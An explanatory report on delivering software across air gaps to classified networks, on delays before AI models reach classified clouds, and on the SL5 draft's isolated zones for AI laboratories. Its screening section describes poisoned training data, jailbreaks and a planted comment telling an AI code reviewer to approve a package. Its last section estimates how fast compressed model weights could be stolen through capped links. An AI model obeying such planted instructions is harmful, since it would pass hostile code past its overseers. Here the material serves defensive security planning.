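High-side staff sometimes have to change code themselves. *No Gaps, No Downtime*, a blog post by Mattermost, which sells collaboration software to the military, gives the example of an air operations center. Staff managing live airspace can't wait for the developers' next sprint, a fixed work period that often lasts two weeks. But each urgent fix starts or extends a second branch, a line of versions that exists only on the high side.

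The engineer's two lines should be easy to bring down. But if the engineer had made the loader skip any record shorter than one sensor's header, a reviewer might have had to remove the header's length, and the code wouldn't have worked without it. A fix may also call a high-side module that the low-side team isn't allowed to see.

Meanwhile, the low-side team keeps working. By the time the fix comes down, the researcher may have split the file-reading function in two, leaving no obvious place for the engineer's lines. The researcher then has to work out what the engineer intended and rewrite the fix.

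Until a fix becomes part of the low-side code, staff have to reapply it to every new version. With five outstanding fixes and a release every two weeks, they would have to reapply fixes 130 times a year, and could forget one each time.

### How old the high-side code is

Suppose the low-side team completes a release every R days, and each release starts running on the high side L days after it is completed. The high-side code is then L days old when it starts running and L + R days old when the next release replaces it. Its age rises steadily in between, so the average is L + R/2 days.

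With a release every 14 days and a lead time of 10 days, the high-side code is between 10 and 24 days old, and 17 days old on average. The team could release more often, shorten the lead time or do both:

| Arrangement | R | L | Average age | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 days | 10 days | 17 days | 24 days |
| Release twice as often | 7 days | 10 days | 13.5 days | 17 days |
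| Halve the lead time | 14 days | 5 days | 12 days | 19 days |
| Do both | 7 days | 5 days | 8.5 days | 12 days |

Halving the lead time lowers the average age more, but doubling the number of releases lowers the greatest age more. Each day cut from the lead time lowers the average by a day, compared with half a day for each day cut from the release interval. Doubling the releases also doubles the reviews, from 26 a year to 52. If the extra work lengthens the lead time by 3.5 days, the average age returns to 17 days.

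The same delay applies to security patches. If a supplier publishes a patch at a random point in the 14-day cycle, the patch waits an average of 7 days for the next release and then takes 10 days to reach the high side. The high side therefore runs the vulnerable version for an average of 17 days, and up to 24, after the patch is public. Adding a week's delay for newly published packages raises the average to 24 days. Isolation makes an attack harder during this time, but an attacker can learn about the flaw from the patch and exploit it with a malicious file.

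For this reason, urgent patches should go up separately instead of waiting for the next release. A patch then takes 10 days, or perhaps 2 if reviewers put it first. More frequent releases for everything would take a lot of extra work to speed up a few patches.

### Gaps between commercial and classified clouds

A fast release process doesn't help if the high-side cloud lacks a service that the code needs. Cloud companies run their classified regions, or groups of data centers, separately from their commercial ones, and services need authorization there before agencies can use them. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models was authorized for IL4 and IL5, which are unclassified, in September 2024. It was authorized for the Top Secret cloud early in 2025, and DISA approved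 it for IL6, which covers Secret data, in early February. A team that built a program on the service at IL5 as soon as it was authorized would have waited four to five months to run it at IL6.

Training tools can also arrive late. In January, Microsoft (2025) announced authorization for 26 more products in its Top Secret cloud, including Azure Machine Learning, which teams use to train and manage models. Until then, a training pipeline built on Azure Machine Learning had no authorized counterpart in that cloud.

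Even an authorized service may offer fewer models. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed the models available in Azure Government, its unclassified government cloud, and told customers they could not use any model or version not on the list.

Hardware can also prevent an agency from using a model. In May 2026, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies on classified clouds could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT because those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require a lot of power and specialized liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, though the administration was redirecting another $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies faced a significant delay, because companies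 can't quickly convert a commercial data center to classified use.

As a workaround, the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, which runs more efficiently on the new chips but also works on the previous generation. A team choosing a model for the high side should check that it runs on the processors already there.

Two platforms may also offer the same kind of model with different features. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an anonymous official who said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, had no API, the interface through which other programs call a model. The time saving is one person's estimate, but the missing API matters to any software team because programs that call a model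 won't work on a platform that offers only a chat window.

### When AI models reached classified networks

Public dates for three OpenAI models make it possible to calculate the delay between commercial and classified release. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that a model based on GPT-4 had gone live in an isolated government cloud. DefenseScoop quoted Microsoft's announcement that agencies could use GPT-4o in the Top Secret cloud. Microsoft offered GPT-5.2 to commercial customers in December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and to classified users the next month (Microsoft, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*, 2026).

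| Model | Public release | Arrival in a classified cloud | Delay | Status on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | May 2, 2024 | 415 days | Running, but still awaiting testing and accreditation |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025 | 248 days | Authorized for Top Secret |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 35 days | Available in the Secret and Top Secret clouds |

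The drop from 415 days to 35 partly reflects work that Microsoft had to do only once. The company spent 18 months on the isolated GPT-4 system, including overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. Later models could probably build on that experience and equipment. The GPT-4 system was also static: the model could read files but not learn from them. This kept secrets out of the model, but it also meant that the high-side model stayed the same while commercial ones improved, so the two sides could end up on different versions.

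A model can be available in a classified cloud without an agency using it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized in classified settings. But Microsoft's OpenAI service had held IL6 authorization for about a year. The most likely explanation is that the service was available but few Pentagon programs had adopted it. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, more cautiously describes Claude as "among the only" approved models and traces its access to a 2024 deal with Palantir and AWS.

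OpenAI also agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The table omits this agreement because its date doesn't show when staff could first run the model on classified data.

Other models followed in 2026, but officials have given only vague dates. In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that it had deployed OpenAI's technology "in the last few weeks", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026). He did not name a version. In May, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), listed eight companies that would deploy AI at IL6 and at Impact Level 7 (IL7), a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to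 deploy their AI* (2026) noted that some were still finalizing their contracts. By September, users of Maven, a military system from Palantir, had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok, xAI's model, Michael told reporters.

A high side can also lose access to a model. The Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In September, Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers. He had predicted minimal disruption because workflows were similar across models, but he also called Claude particularly good at coding. Any team with prompts or tests written for Claude would have had to recheck them on the replacement model.

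### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy directing the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that staff could have the latest models "within 30 days of public release". The Department of War (2026) made this a primary criterion for buying models and planned to offer them through GenAI.mil at all classification levels. It also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that aren't set by law. The strategy doesn't specify a penalty for a late model, so 30 days is better understood as a target than a strict deadline.

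The Pentagon does not appear to have met it on classified networks. GPT-5.2 took 35 days to reach Microsoft's classified clouds, although OpenAI had released the model before Hegseth signed the memo. In May, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, still couldn't use the newest versions of ChatGPT. GenAI.mil was still limited to unclassified work in April. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) quotes an official who wanted to extend it to IL6 and IL7, and in July the Pentagon still described this as a plan.

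Deliveries to the unclassified platform were also slow. In January, Hegseth said Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month, Air University reported. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the platform on February 9 (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). By June, the company expected a launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). Officials announced both additions on August 31 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), 203 days after OpenAI's announcement.

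GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, so isolation from the internet is unlikely to be the main cause of those delays, and approval may be a larger one. Cameron Stanley, who leads the office responsible for the target, said that authorization to operate can take up to two years and that models may be outdated by the time users get them. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, also reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents that would do some of the authorization paperwork.

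### Ways to keep the sides matched

A software team has little control over when a cloud company upgrades a classified region, but it can avoid building on services that the region lacks. The Navy's Overmatch Software Armory goes further and uses the same tools and automation at IL6 as at lower levels, according to Mattermost. Someone has to provide those tools on the high side first. A DISA engineer told AFCEA that when the agency began this work, around 2020, SIPRNet had no department-wide software factory. With this approach, someone must pay for a second set of tools, and low-side developers can't use new features until the high side has them.

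The team also needs one authoritative repository for each piece of code. The data loader's repository should be on the low side, while classified modules and configuration files stay in a high-side one. The high side has a copy of the loader that nobody edits except in an emergency. The drawback is that a high-side engineer who wants a small improvement has to request it and wait for the next release.

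Scheduled releases make that wait predictable and let reviewers and data transfer agents plan their time, but a finished change may have to wait until the next date. Software can also keep a bad release out of use. *How Second Front Game Warden enables classified workloads on AWS*, by Sims, Minichino and Diepenbrock, describes a commercial platform that can block a version or return to an earlier one if a security problem exceeds the agency's limit. Their employers sell the platform and the cloud it runs on. Returning to an earlier version protects the high side but creates drift, so the low-side team needs to know when it happens.

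The team can find drift before it causes a failure by comparing manifests, which list the exact version and hash of everything the program uses, including packages, drivers, the data format and model weights. The low-side team sends its manifest up with each release, and a high-side program compares it with what is running there. This is better than sending down a full list of high-side software, which would help an attacker choose which vulnerabilities to exploit. A reviewer can then release a short result, such as "two packages differ". Automating this takes some work, and the comparison will miss anything that nobody thought to list.

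Compatibility tests show whether a difference between versions matters. The low-side team keeps one machine on the high side's current versions and tests every change there. For the loader, both sides could read the same 100 stand-in records and check that the batches are identical. Two versions each of a library, the data format and the model make eight combinations, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of work. It is usually enough to test the versions the high side has now and the set it will receive next.

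The high-side staff need to keep a separate list of urgent fixes, and the installation program rejects any release that doesn't include or replace every fix on it. If a fix is too sensitive to bring down, they can ask to release a general description and let the low-side team re-create the fix from that. This means writing the fix twice, and the second version may behave differently. For the engineer's two-line fix, the description "skip records with a length of zero" would be enough for the researcher to write the same check in her own version of the loader. Once that version is running on the high side, the engineer can remove the original fix from the list.

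## Measuring and shortening the wait

The researcher now has her own version of the fix for empty records, and it has to go up to the high side like any other change. Suppose this takes ten days. Before trying to shorten the wait, the team needs to know what happened to the package during those days.

### Where ten days can go

Lead time, from a finished change on the low side to that change running on the high side, has four parts. Work is the time when a person or program is doing something to the package. Queueing is the time it spends waiting for someone to be free. An approved package may also wait for a scheduled transfer, such as a weekly disc run. Rework is all the time that a rejection adds, including the second wait for a reviewer. The researcher's ten days might look like this:

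| Time | Event | Hours since the last event | Part of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The researcher finishes the change. | – | – |
| Monday, 11:00 | She submits the package. | 2 | Work |
| Thursday, 11:00 | A reviewer opens it. | 72 | Queueing |
| Thursday, 12:00 | The reviewer rejects it because the hash list omits a file. | 1 | Work |
| Thursday, 15:00 | She submits it again. | 3 | Rework |
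| Monday, 15:00 | The reviewer opens it again. | 96 | Rework |
| Monday, 16:00 | The reviewer approves it. | 1 | Rework |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | The weekly disc run starts. | 48 | Scheduled transfer |
| Wednesday, 17:00 | The disc reaches the high side. | 1 | Work |
| Thursday, 8:00 | An administrator starts the installation. | 15 | Queueing |
| Thursday, 9:00 | The loader is running. | 1 | Work |

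Of the 240 hours, rework took 100, queueing 87, waiting for the disc run 48 and work only 5, so a faster scanner would make almost no difference. Checking the hash list before submission would have avoided the rework, but it would not have shortened the total wait if discs still went up only on Wednesdays. The reviewer would have approved the package on the first Thursday, and it would then have waited six days for the same disc. With both the check and a daily disc run, the loader would have been running on the first Friday, after four days.

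The team should record the time of every event in the table and keep one ticket number for each package, because a new ticket after a rejection would restart the clock and hide the rework. The measured wait for review also depends on which event ends it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a commercial software company, counts the wait as over only when a person other than the code's author responds. Automated reviewers may comment within seconds, and counting those comments would make the wait seem close to zero.

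The last few events happen on the high side, where even a timestamp needs review before release, so it is easier to send the low-side times up with the package, have a high-side program calculate the delays, and release a monthly summary. The summary should give the median and the slowest tenth, since one package stuck for three months can distort an average.

Some delays occur before the first step in the table. The Department of Defense's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025), a study of building automated security checks into frequent software releases, recommends measuring how long contracting and certification take, as well as coding and release, because technical metrics can miss contracting and certification. Some Air Force staff said in the study that an agreement to use another organization's development platform could take up to six months with the standard federal form, but 30 days with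 a simpler quote.

Long waits for release also occur without an air gap. *An Empirical Study of Architecting for Continuous Delivery and Deployment* (2018) reports that six participants had changes ready at least a few times a month but put them into use only a few times a year.

### Why a busy reviewer means a long queue

The simplest model of a review queue has one reviewer and packages that arrive at random. If the reviewer can handle μ packages a day and λ arrive, the mean time from submission to decision, including the review itself, is W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ) days. For a reviewer who can handle 10 packages a day, this gives:

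| Packages arriving per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The wait rises so steeply because a reviewer with spare time on a quiet morning can't start on packages that haven't arrived. When a busy morning creates a backlog, the reviewer can work through it only in the time left after handling new arrivals. With 8 arrivals a day, that is enough time to clear two extra packages a day, but with 9.5, clearing one takes two days.

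The formula assumes that packages arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, that the reviewer takes packages in order, and that nobody withdraws one. It gives the long-run average wait in working days. Teams that all submit just before a weekly deadline will wait longer than the formula predicts. More uniform reviews would shorten the wait. If every review took the same time, the two-day wait would fall to about one day.

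The model also leaves out rejections, which add to the reviewer's load because rejected packages must be reviewed again. Suppose 8 new packages arrive each day and the reviewer sends back one in five, with the same odds on every attempt. The reviewer then has 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 reviews to do a day, and the queue grows without limit. If the reviewer sends back one in ten, the average package spends a full day in review instead of half a day, not counting the time for repairs.

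### What the published figures measure

Most public figures on the delay come from organizations with a product to sell or a program to promote. One comes from the Route Fifty opinion piece on low-to-high development. JFrog, which sells package-management software, describes a law enforcement agency with an isolated network. Second Front Systems, the company behind the Game Warden platform, makes its claim in a press release. The U.S. Air Force's *DoD Program Value* lists the benefits of a Pentagon software program. In *Overmatch Software Armory*, Johnson, George and Jenkins describe a software factory that their own Navy center built.

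*Cybersecurity and DoD System Development* (Kuzio de Naray, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) is a less promotional source. It is a survey by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization.

| Source | Date | Figure or finding | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route Fifty | 2021 | Six weeks against six months to deliver new capability | None given | Contractor's point of view |
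| JFrog | Undated | Developer time per package cut from 30 minutes to about 5 | One customer's case | Sells the product |
| Second Front Systems | 2026 | Deployment cut "from years to weeks" | None given | Sells the platform |
| U.S. Air Force | Undated | Fixes in minutes instead of weeks or months | None given | Promotes its own program |
| Johnson and colleagues | 2024 | More than 70 remote installations on ships in 2023; visiting teams used to spend weeks aboard | Account of their own program | Work for the center that built it |
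| Kuzio de Naray and colleagues | 2021 | Five of 18 responses call the difficulties of classified and unclassified development unresolved | Survey and interviews | Pentagon commissioned the study |
| Department of Defense | 2025 | Up to six months, or 30 days, for a platform agreement | Interviews | Assesses its own progress |

The Route Fifty claim is about low-side development combined with agile methods, in which teams work in short cycles and adjust to feedback. Even if the figures are right, agile methods could account for much of the difference. The period also includes the time spent writing the software, so it is a poor measure of how long a finished package waits.

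JFrog's case is closer to an actual import. Developers used to open a ticket, wait for approval and keep checking whether the package had arrived. The 30 minutes seems too short for all of that unless it covers only the developer's own effort, in which case the saving of more than 80% would be in work, not lead time. That would still be useful, because the agency brings in more than 1,000 packages a month, and saving 25 minutes on each would free over 400 hours a month. Security also improved, because the old process scanned packages only after they had entered the development network, while the new one scans them before they enter.

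The Navy's impressive figures are for delivery to ships. In the first test, the Navy sent a small application over NIPRNet, the unclassified network, to a ship in port. The test shows that remote installation can replace a visiting team, but it didn't involve the additional checks needed to move software into a classified network.

The survey by Kuzio de Naray and colleagues gives no transfer times. Two responses described teams that had adapted DevSecOps to physically isolated environments. The survey had only 18 responses, and 12 came from testers, who may notice different problems than developers waiting for a release do.

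In 2018 the SEI said there was no known dataset of metrics for this kind of development in air-gapped and similarly restricted environments. There is more data now, but it doesn't measure the crossing between networks separately. About 78 programs follow the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, a set of rules for buying software in frequent releases, and report metrics twice a year. The Department of Defense says three-quarters of them deliver software in less than six months. It also cites a 2024 assessment by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The assessment found that 75 to 80% of 40 major weapons programs had adopted modern methods, and that almost half of those delivered software in less than four months.

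These figures cover entire programs, from writing code to delivery, so a team that wants to know its own transfer delay will have to measure it. The department's own study drew on interviews with 36 practitioners from 19 software organizations about their practices, including release frequency and lead times. It described program metrics as spread among several reporting systems.

### More code for the same reviewers

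AI coding tools could make the queue much longer. He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests merged into the main program per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed at the company, so the study's main estimate of the effect of AI use is smaller, at about 1.5 times.

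The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. In the queue model, any team whose reviewers had been busy more than about 48% of the time (1.5 ÷ 3.1) would now have a queue that never stopped growing. The real threshold was probably lower, since the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The company coped mainly by having people review less:

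| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Careful review remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of merged changes with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The overall delay fell again only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

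The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse. But reversals miss many defects, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and the company was an unusually favorable place to try AI tools. It was also checking its own employees' work for ordinary mistakes, while a reviewer at the boundary of a classified network has to consider deliberate sabotage too. If a low-side team adopts AI tools and its reviewers can't skip packages, lead time could rise sharply even though each change takes less time to write.

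### What each remedy gives up

The easiest improvement is to run the boundary's automated checks on the low side before submission. This reduces rejections without removing any later check. *DIB SWAP Program Visits Questions and Observations* (2019), from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that programs almost always left testing and certification to the end. It recommended automated testing so that critical updates could go out in days to weeks.

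The Navy factory that Johnson and colleagues describe puts each application through eight automated tests, including scans of the source code and the running program and a search for classified words. Developers have 21 days to deal with the findings, so rework alone could take that long. Automation weakens security when a passing result replaces a human reader, because nobody then looks for problems the tests don't cover. An attacker who has the same scanner can also keep changing a malicious file until it passes.

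Smaller packages are easier to read, and a fault in one doesn't delay the others. Suppose the team in the queue model splits each package in half, so that 16 arrive each day instead of 8. If the reviewer can handle 20 of these a day, the mean wait falls from half a day to a quarter of a day. But some work, such as forms and scans, takes the same time whatever the package's size. A reviewer who handles 10 full-size packages in an eight-hour day spends 48 minutes on each. If 5 of those minutes are fixed, splitting the packages barely shortens the wait, and if 15 are fixed, the queue grows without limit. Small packages also let an attacker spread a hostile change across several harmless-looking pieces, so someone should regularly read the assembled program.

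Preapproved sources let a team skip part of the review. Iron Bank, the Pentagon's container repository, held more than 1,200 images in early 2025. According to Kuzio de Naray and colleagues, the whole department accepts its approvals at every classification level. Only one response in their survey mentioned using such a repository, and that organization preferred to control its own. That caution is understandable, because one compromised image could reach every program that trusts the shared source. The high side still needs to check signatures and rescan what it holds.

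Sorting packages by risk would also shorten the queue. Changes to a help page might get a brief check, while a new library gets a full review. If half of the 9.5 packages arriving each day no longer needed the reviewer, the mean wait would fall from two days to about 0.2. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the packages left in the queue would be the harder ones. Attackers would also try to make hostile code look routine. Giving a full review to a random tenth of the low-risk packages would catch some of these attempts and show whether the sorting rules work.

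Adding reviewers shortens the wait without making each review less thorough. If a second, equally fast reviewer shares the queue of 9.5 packages a day, the mean wait drops from two working days to about one hour. The queue stays short because each reviewer is busy less than half the time, though a manager may see the idle time as wasteful. The drawbacks are cost, the long wait for clearances, and one more person whom an adversary could bribe or deceive. Requiring both reviewers to approve every package, one after the other, would improve security but raise the mean wait to four days.

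Most teams would do well to start by running automated checks earlier and transferring more often, then add reviewers if the queue is still long. They should reduce human review only after that, and only for packages whose failure would do little harm.

### How much of the delay is cultural

DISA's Matthew Palmer considers the agency's main obstacle cultural, not technical, which fits the queue model. A manager who insists on approving every release is a single reviewer with many other duties, so packages can wait for days even when there is little to check. Palmer's example of success was a project for U.S. Strategic Command, which oversees US nuclear forces. AFCEA reported that the command required developers to use the DevSecOps process and made funding depend on it.

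A similar example comes from the Department of Defense command that processes military recruits. Two attempts to replace an old applicant-tracking system had failed. For the third, senior leaders gave the project's head the deciding vote, so no single office could block a decision. The team found that many of the policies in its way were stricter than higher-level regulations required, and it then delivered working software every two weeks. DefenseScoop's *Rapid software delivery is possible inside DoW* recommends setting a target, such as a 30-minute approval process, and letting a team work out how to meet it, citing the Air Force program Kessel Run as an example.

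Legal and technical limits, as well as culture, explain the wait. Kuzio de Naray and colleagues point out that the law bars some high-side information from the low side, and that some classified tests can't run there. They also wrote in 2021 that software could not move automatically to a classified system, which made a fully automated pipeline impossible. That objection has weakened since DISA connected its two software factories in 2025, although Mohseni's announcement does not say that every step is automatic.

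The timestamps can help a team see which explanation fits its delays. If packages wait a week for a manager who approves nearly all of them unchanged, the organization could let that manager approve the process instead of each package. If packages keep failing scans or waiting for a disc, changing the management culture won't help much.

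## Dividing an isolated AI laboratory into zones

An intelligence agency can write ordinary code on the low side because most of its secrets are in the data. Much of an AI company's code is secret too, so the company would have to divide its work differently to get the same protection.

### What an AI company would protect

The most obvious assets are the weights of the company's strongest models. Anyone who copies them can run the models at once, and can also undo their safety training, as Thiergart pointed out in the talk *Security* (2025). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that expect attacks by states, adds research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. It also includes a model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

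Research ideas are harder to contain than weights. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief needs computers and skilled engineers to use a stolen idea, but can then apply it to every later model.

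A company can keep weights on a few servers, but an idea may exist in source code, a design document, a chat thread and several people's heads at once. It may also be very short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even one as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

A company that protects only its weights can put the training servers on the high side and let researchers write code on ordinary laptops. If it also protects its ideas, the training code, the notes on failed experiments and the discussions about what to try next belong on the high side, and researchers have to spend most of their day there. Only generic components can stay on the low side, such as a data loader that just reads several files at once. A data loader that also sets how much of the training data is code, books or web pages may contain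 one of the company's most valuable secrets.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for ideas. Level 1 adds little to basic security, but the higher levels increasingly change how researchers work:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What changes for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Colleagues share sensitive research only with teams that need it. |
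| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Personal devices and USB drives are off limits, and formal compartments restrict access to projects. |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | The most sensitive production systems have an air gap. Remote work is possible only from approved fixed locations, and outside AI coding assistants are off limits. |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | All work on protected ideas takes place at secure sites, on isolated networks. |

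The RAND report does not recommend a level. A company could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, which would leave most research on a connected network. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher levels justify the lost productivity. Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the SL5 draft, argued in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies.

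A more basic objection to moving research onto an isolated network is that an air gap doesn't stop leaks through people, which the workshop's experts considered the biggest threat. These include bribery, casual conversation and former employees. An air gap does stop a remote hacker from copying an entire code repository, so isolation is more useful for protecting a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code than for protecting a trick that someone can explain in a sentence.

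### The zones in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft describes a laboratory that isolates both its weights and its research. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, released version 0.1 in March 2026. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in an earlier RAND report on protecting weights. A system at this level should plausibly withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

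The strictest rules apply to "covered models", which are those whose capabilities pass a threshold that the company sets. The work takes place in four kinds of zone:

| Zone | What happens there | What can enter or run |
|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Outside data waits for screening. | All data from outside enters here first. |
| SL5 Network | Staff develop models and use them internally. | Only outside data that has passed screening can enter. |
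| Confined environments on the SL5 Network | People and AI models run experiments. | Code can run without full human review, but with limited privileges. |
| Weight Enclaves inside the SL5 Network | The company trains, runs and studies covered models. | Only tested and signed code can run. |

The SL5 Network has no connection to outside networks, but it can span several sites over encrypted links. Researchers could therefore work at an office in San Francisco while the computers are elsewhere. This matters for recruitment, since Thiergart doubts top engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. Every site must meet the same physical standards, which draw on US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. Wireless devices are forbidden, and people without the highest internal clearance need an escort.

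The isolated network also has no publicly accessible systems, so a company could not sell online access to a covered model from inside it. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to earn more of their value from internal research than from customers. This is plausible for a laboratory that has nearly automated its research, but one that still depends on selling access to its best model would give up a major source of revenue by isolating it.

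### Screening outside data

This arrangement creates two boundaries, so the SL5 Network is the high side for anything arriving from outside and the low side for anything going on to a Weight Enclave.

At the outer boundary, the company puts all outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems. Besides the ordinary checks on software packages, automated tools look for content designed to attack AI models, such as poisoned training data, which teaches a model a hidden behavior, or a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its rules. The tools check anything a model might read, including code, because an attacker could hide a comment in a software package that instructs an AI code reviewer to approve the package.

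Data that passes can move to the SL5 Network. Data that the tools flag or can't classify goes into quarantine for human review. The company can review all the quarantined data or only a sample, with more intensive review for riskier material.

Reviewing everything the tools flag might be impractical. Suppose a training dataset contains one billion documents, and the tools wrongly flag one in a thousand. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the million false alarms will take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 42 years of full-time work. A company might prefer to discard flagged training documents, since it has plenty of others, but it couldn't discard a software library that it needs.

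### Signing code for the Weight Enclaves

At the inner boundary, the company tests each program and signs it before it can run in a Weight Enclave. The AI processors check the signature themselves, so an attacker who controls the host computer still can't run an unsigned program on them.

An attacker may be able to leak data by combining approved operations, even if every program has a valid signature. For instance, one operation might copy part of the weights into temporary memory, and another might write that memory to a log. The draft suggests that processors could allow operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, engineers could merge small operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, either individually or together.

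The draft also bans interactive coding environments inside Weight Enclaves, so researchers cannot experiment on a covered model in a notebook, a tool for running code a few lines at a time. The ban is likely to be hardest on people who study how models work internally, because they need direct access to the weights and often choose the next measurement after seeing the last one.

The rules are looser on the rest of the SL5 Network, where researchers can test new code quickly in confined environments. The main use the draft describes is automated research, in which a covered model writes and runs experiments. The model stays in the Weight Enclave, and its experiments run outside it. Software outside the confined environments generally still needs approval.

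### The data loader crosses both boundaries

Suppose the researcher now works at such a laboratory. Her workstation is on the SL5 Network, where the company keeps its training data, and her loader will supply data for training a covered model.

1. The parallel-reading library comes from the internet, so it first goes to the staging area. The screening tools flag a test file full of strange text, and a reviewer clears it.
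2. The researcher writes her fifty lines on the SL5 Network and runs them in a confined environment with a small model. She can use real training data and read every error message in full, so she finds the empty record and fixes the fault the same day.
3. The main training run involves the covered model's weights. The company tests and signs the loader and the library before they enter the Weight Enclave.
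4. The loader fails in the Weight Enclave because thousands of processors open files at once, which didn't happen in the small test. The error log and the loss curve go back to the SL5 Network over a link with a speed limit.
5. She fixes the loader on the SL5 Network, and the company tests and signs the new version.

She is much better off here than on the low side of a classified program, because she can find most bugs before the code reaches the inner boundary. But she works on an isolated network all day. If she wrote the loader outside, her code would have to go through staging, and someone would have to release the results to her. The draft adds no procedure for releasing results from the SL5 Network to the outside, so the company would need to create one. It might resemble the review that US defense contractors use for classified files.

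### The cap on outgoing data

The draft relies on a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, an attacker cannot steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method. Hardware enforces the limit, so it works even if nobody notices the attack.

If the cap is 1 megabit per second, the link can carry about 10.8 GB per day. Stealing the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 185 days, even if the thief had the whole link.

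Compression could make the theft much faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief who could retrain the model afterward could probably shrink the weights to about one bit per parameter. The trillion-parameter model would then be only 125 GB.

| Cap | Data available to researchers per day | Time to steal 2 TB | Time to steal a 125 GB compressed copy |
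|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabits per second | 1.08 GB | About 5 years | 116 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 GB | 185 days | 12 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 108 GB | 19 days | 28 hours |

A company should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, not the file it normally stores. It also has to count all the links. If three Weight Enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1-megabit link, a thief with access to all three could take a third of the weights from each and finish in about 62 days. The draft tells companies to base the limit on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, but it doesn't set a threshold.

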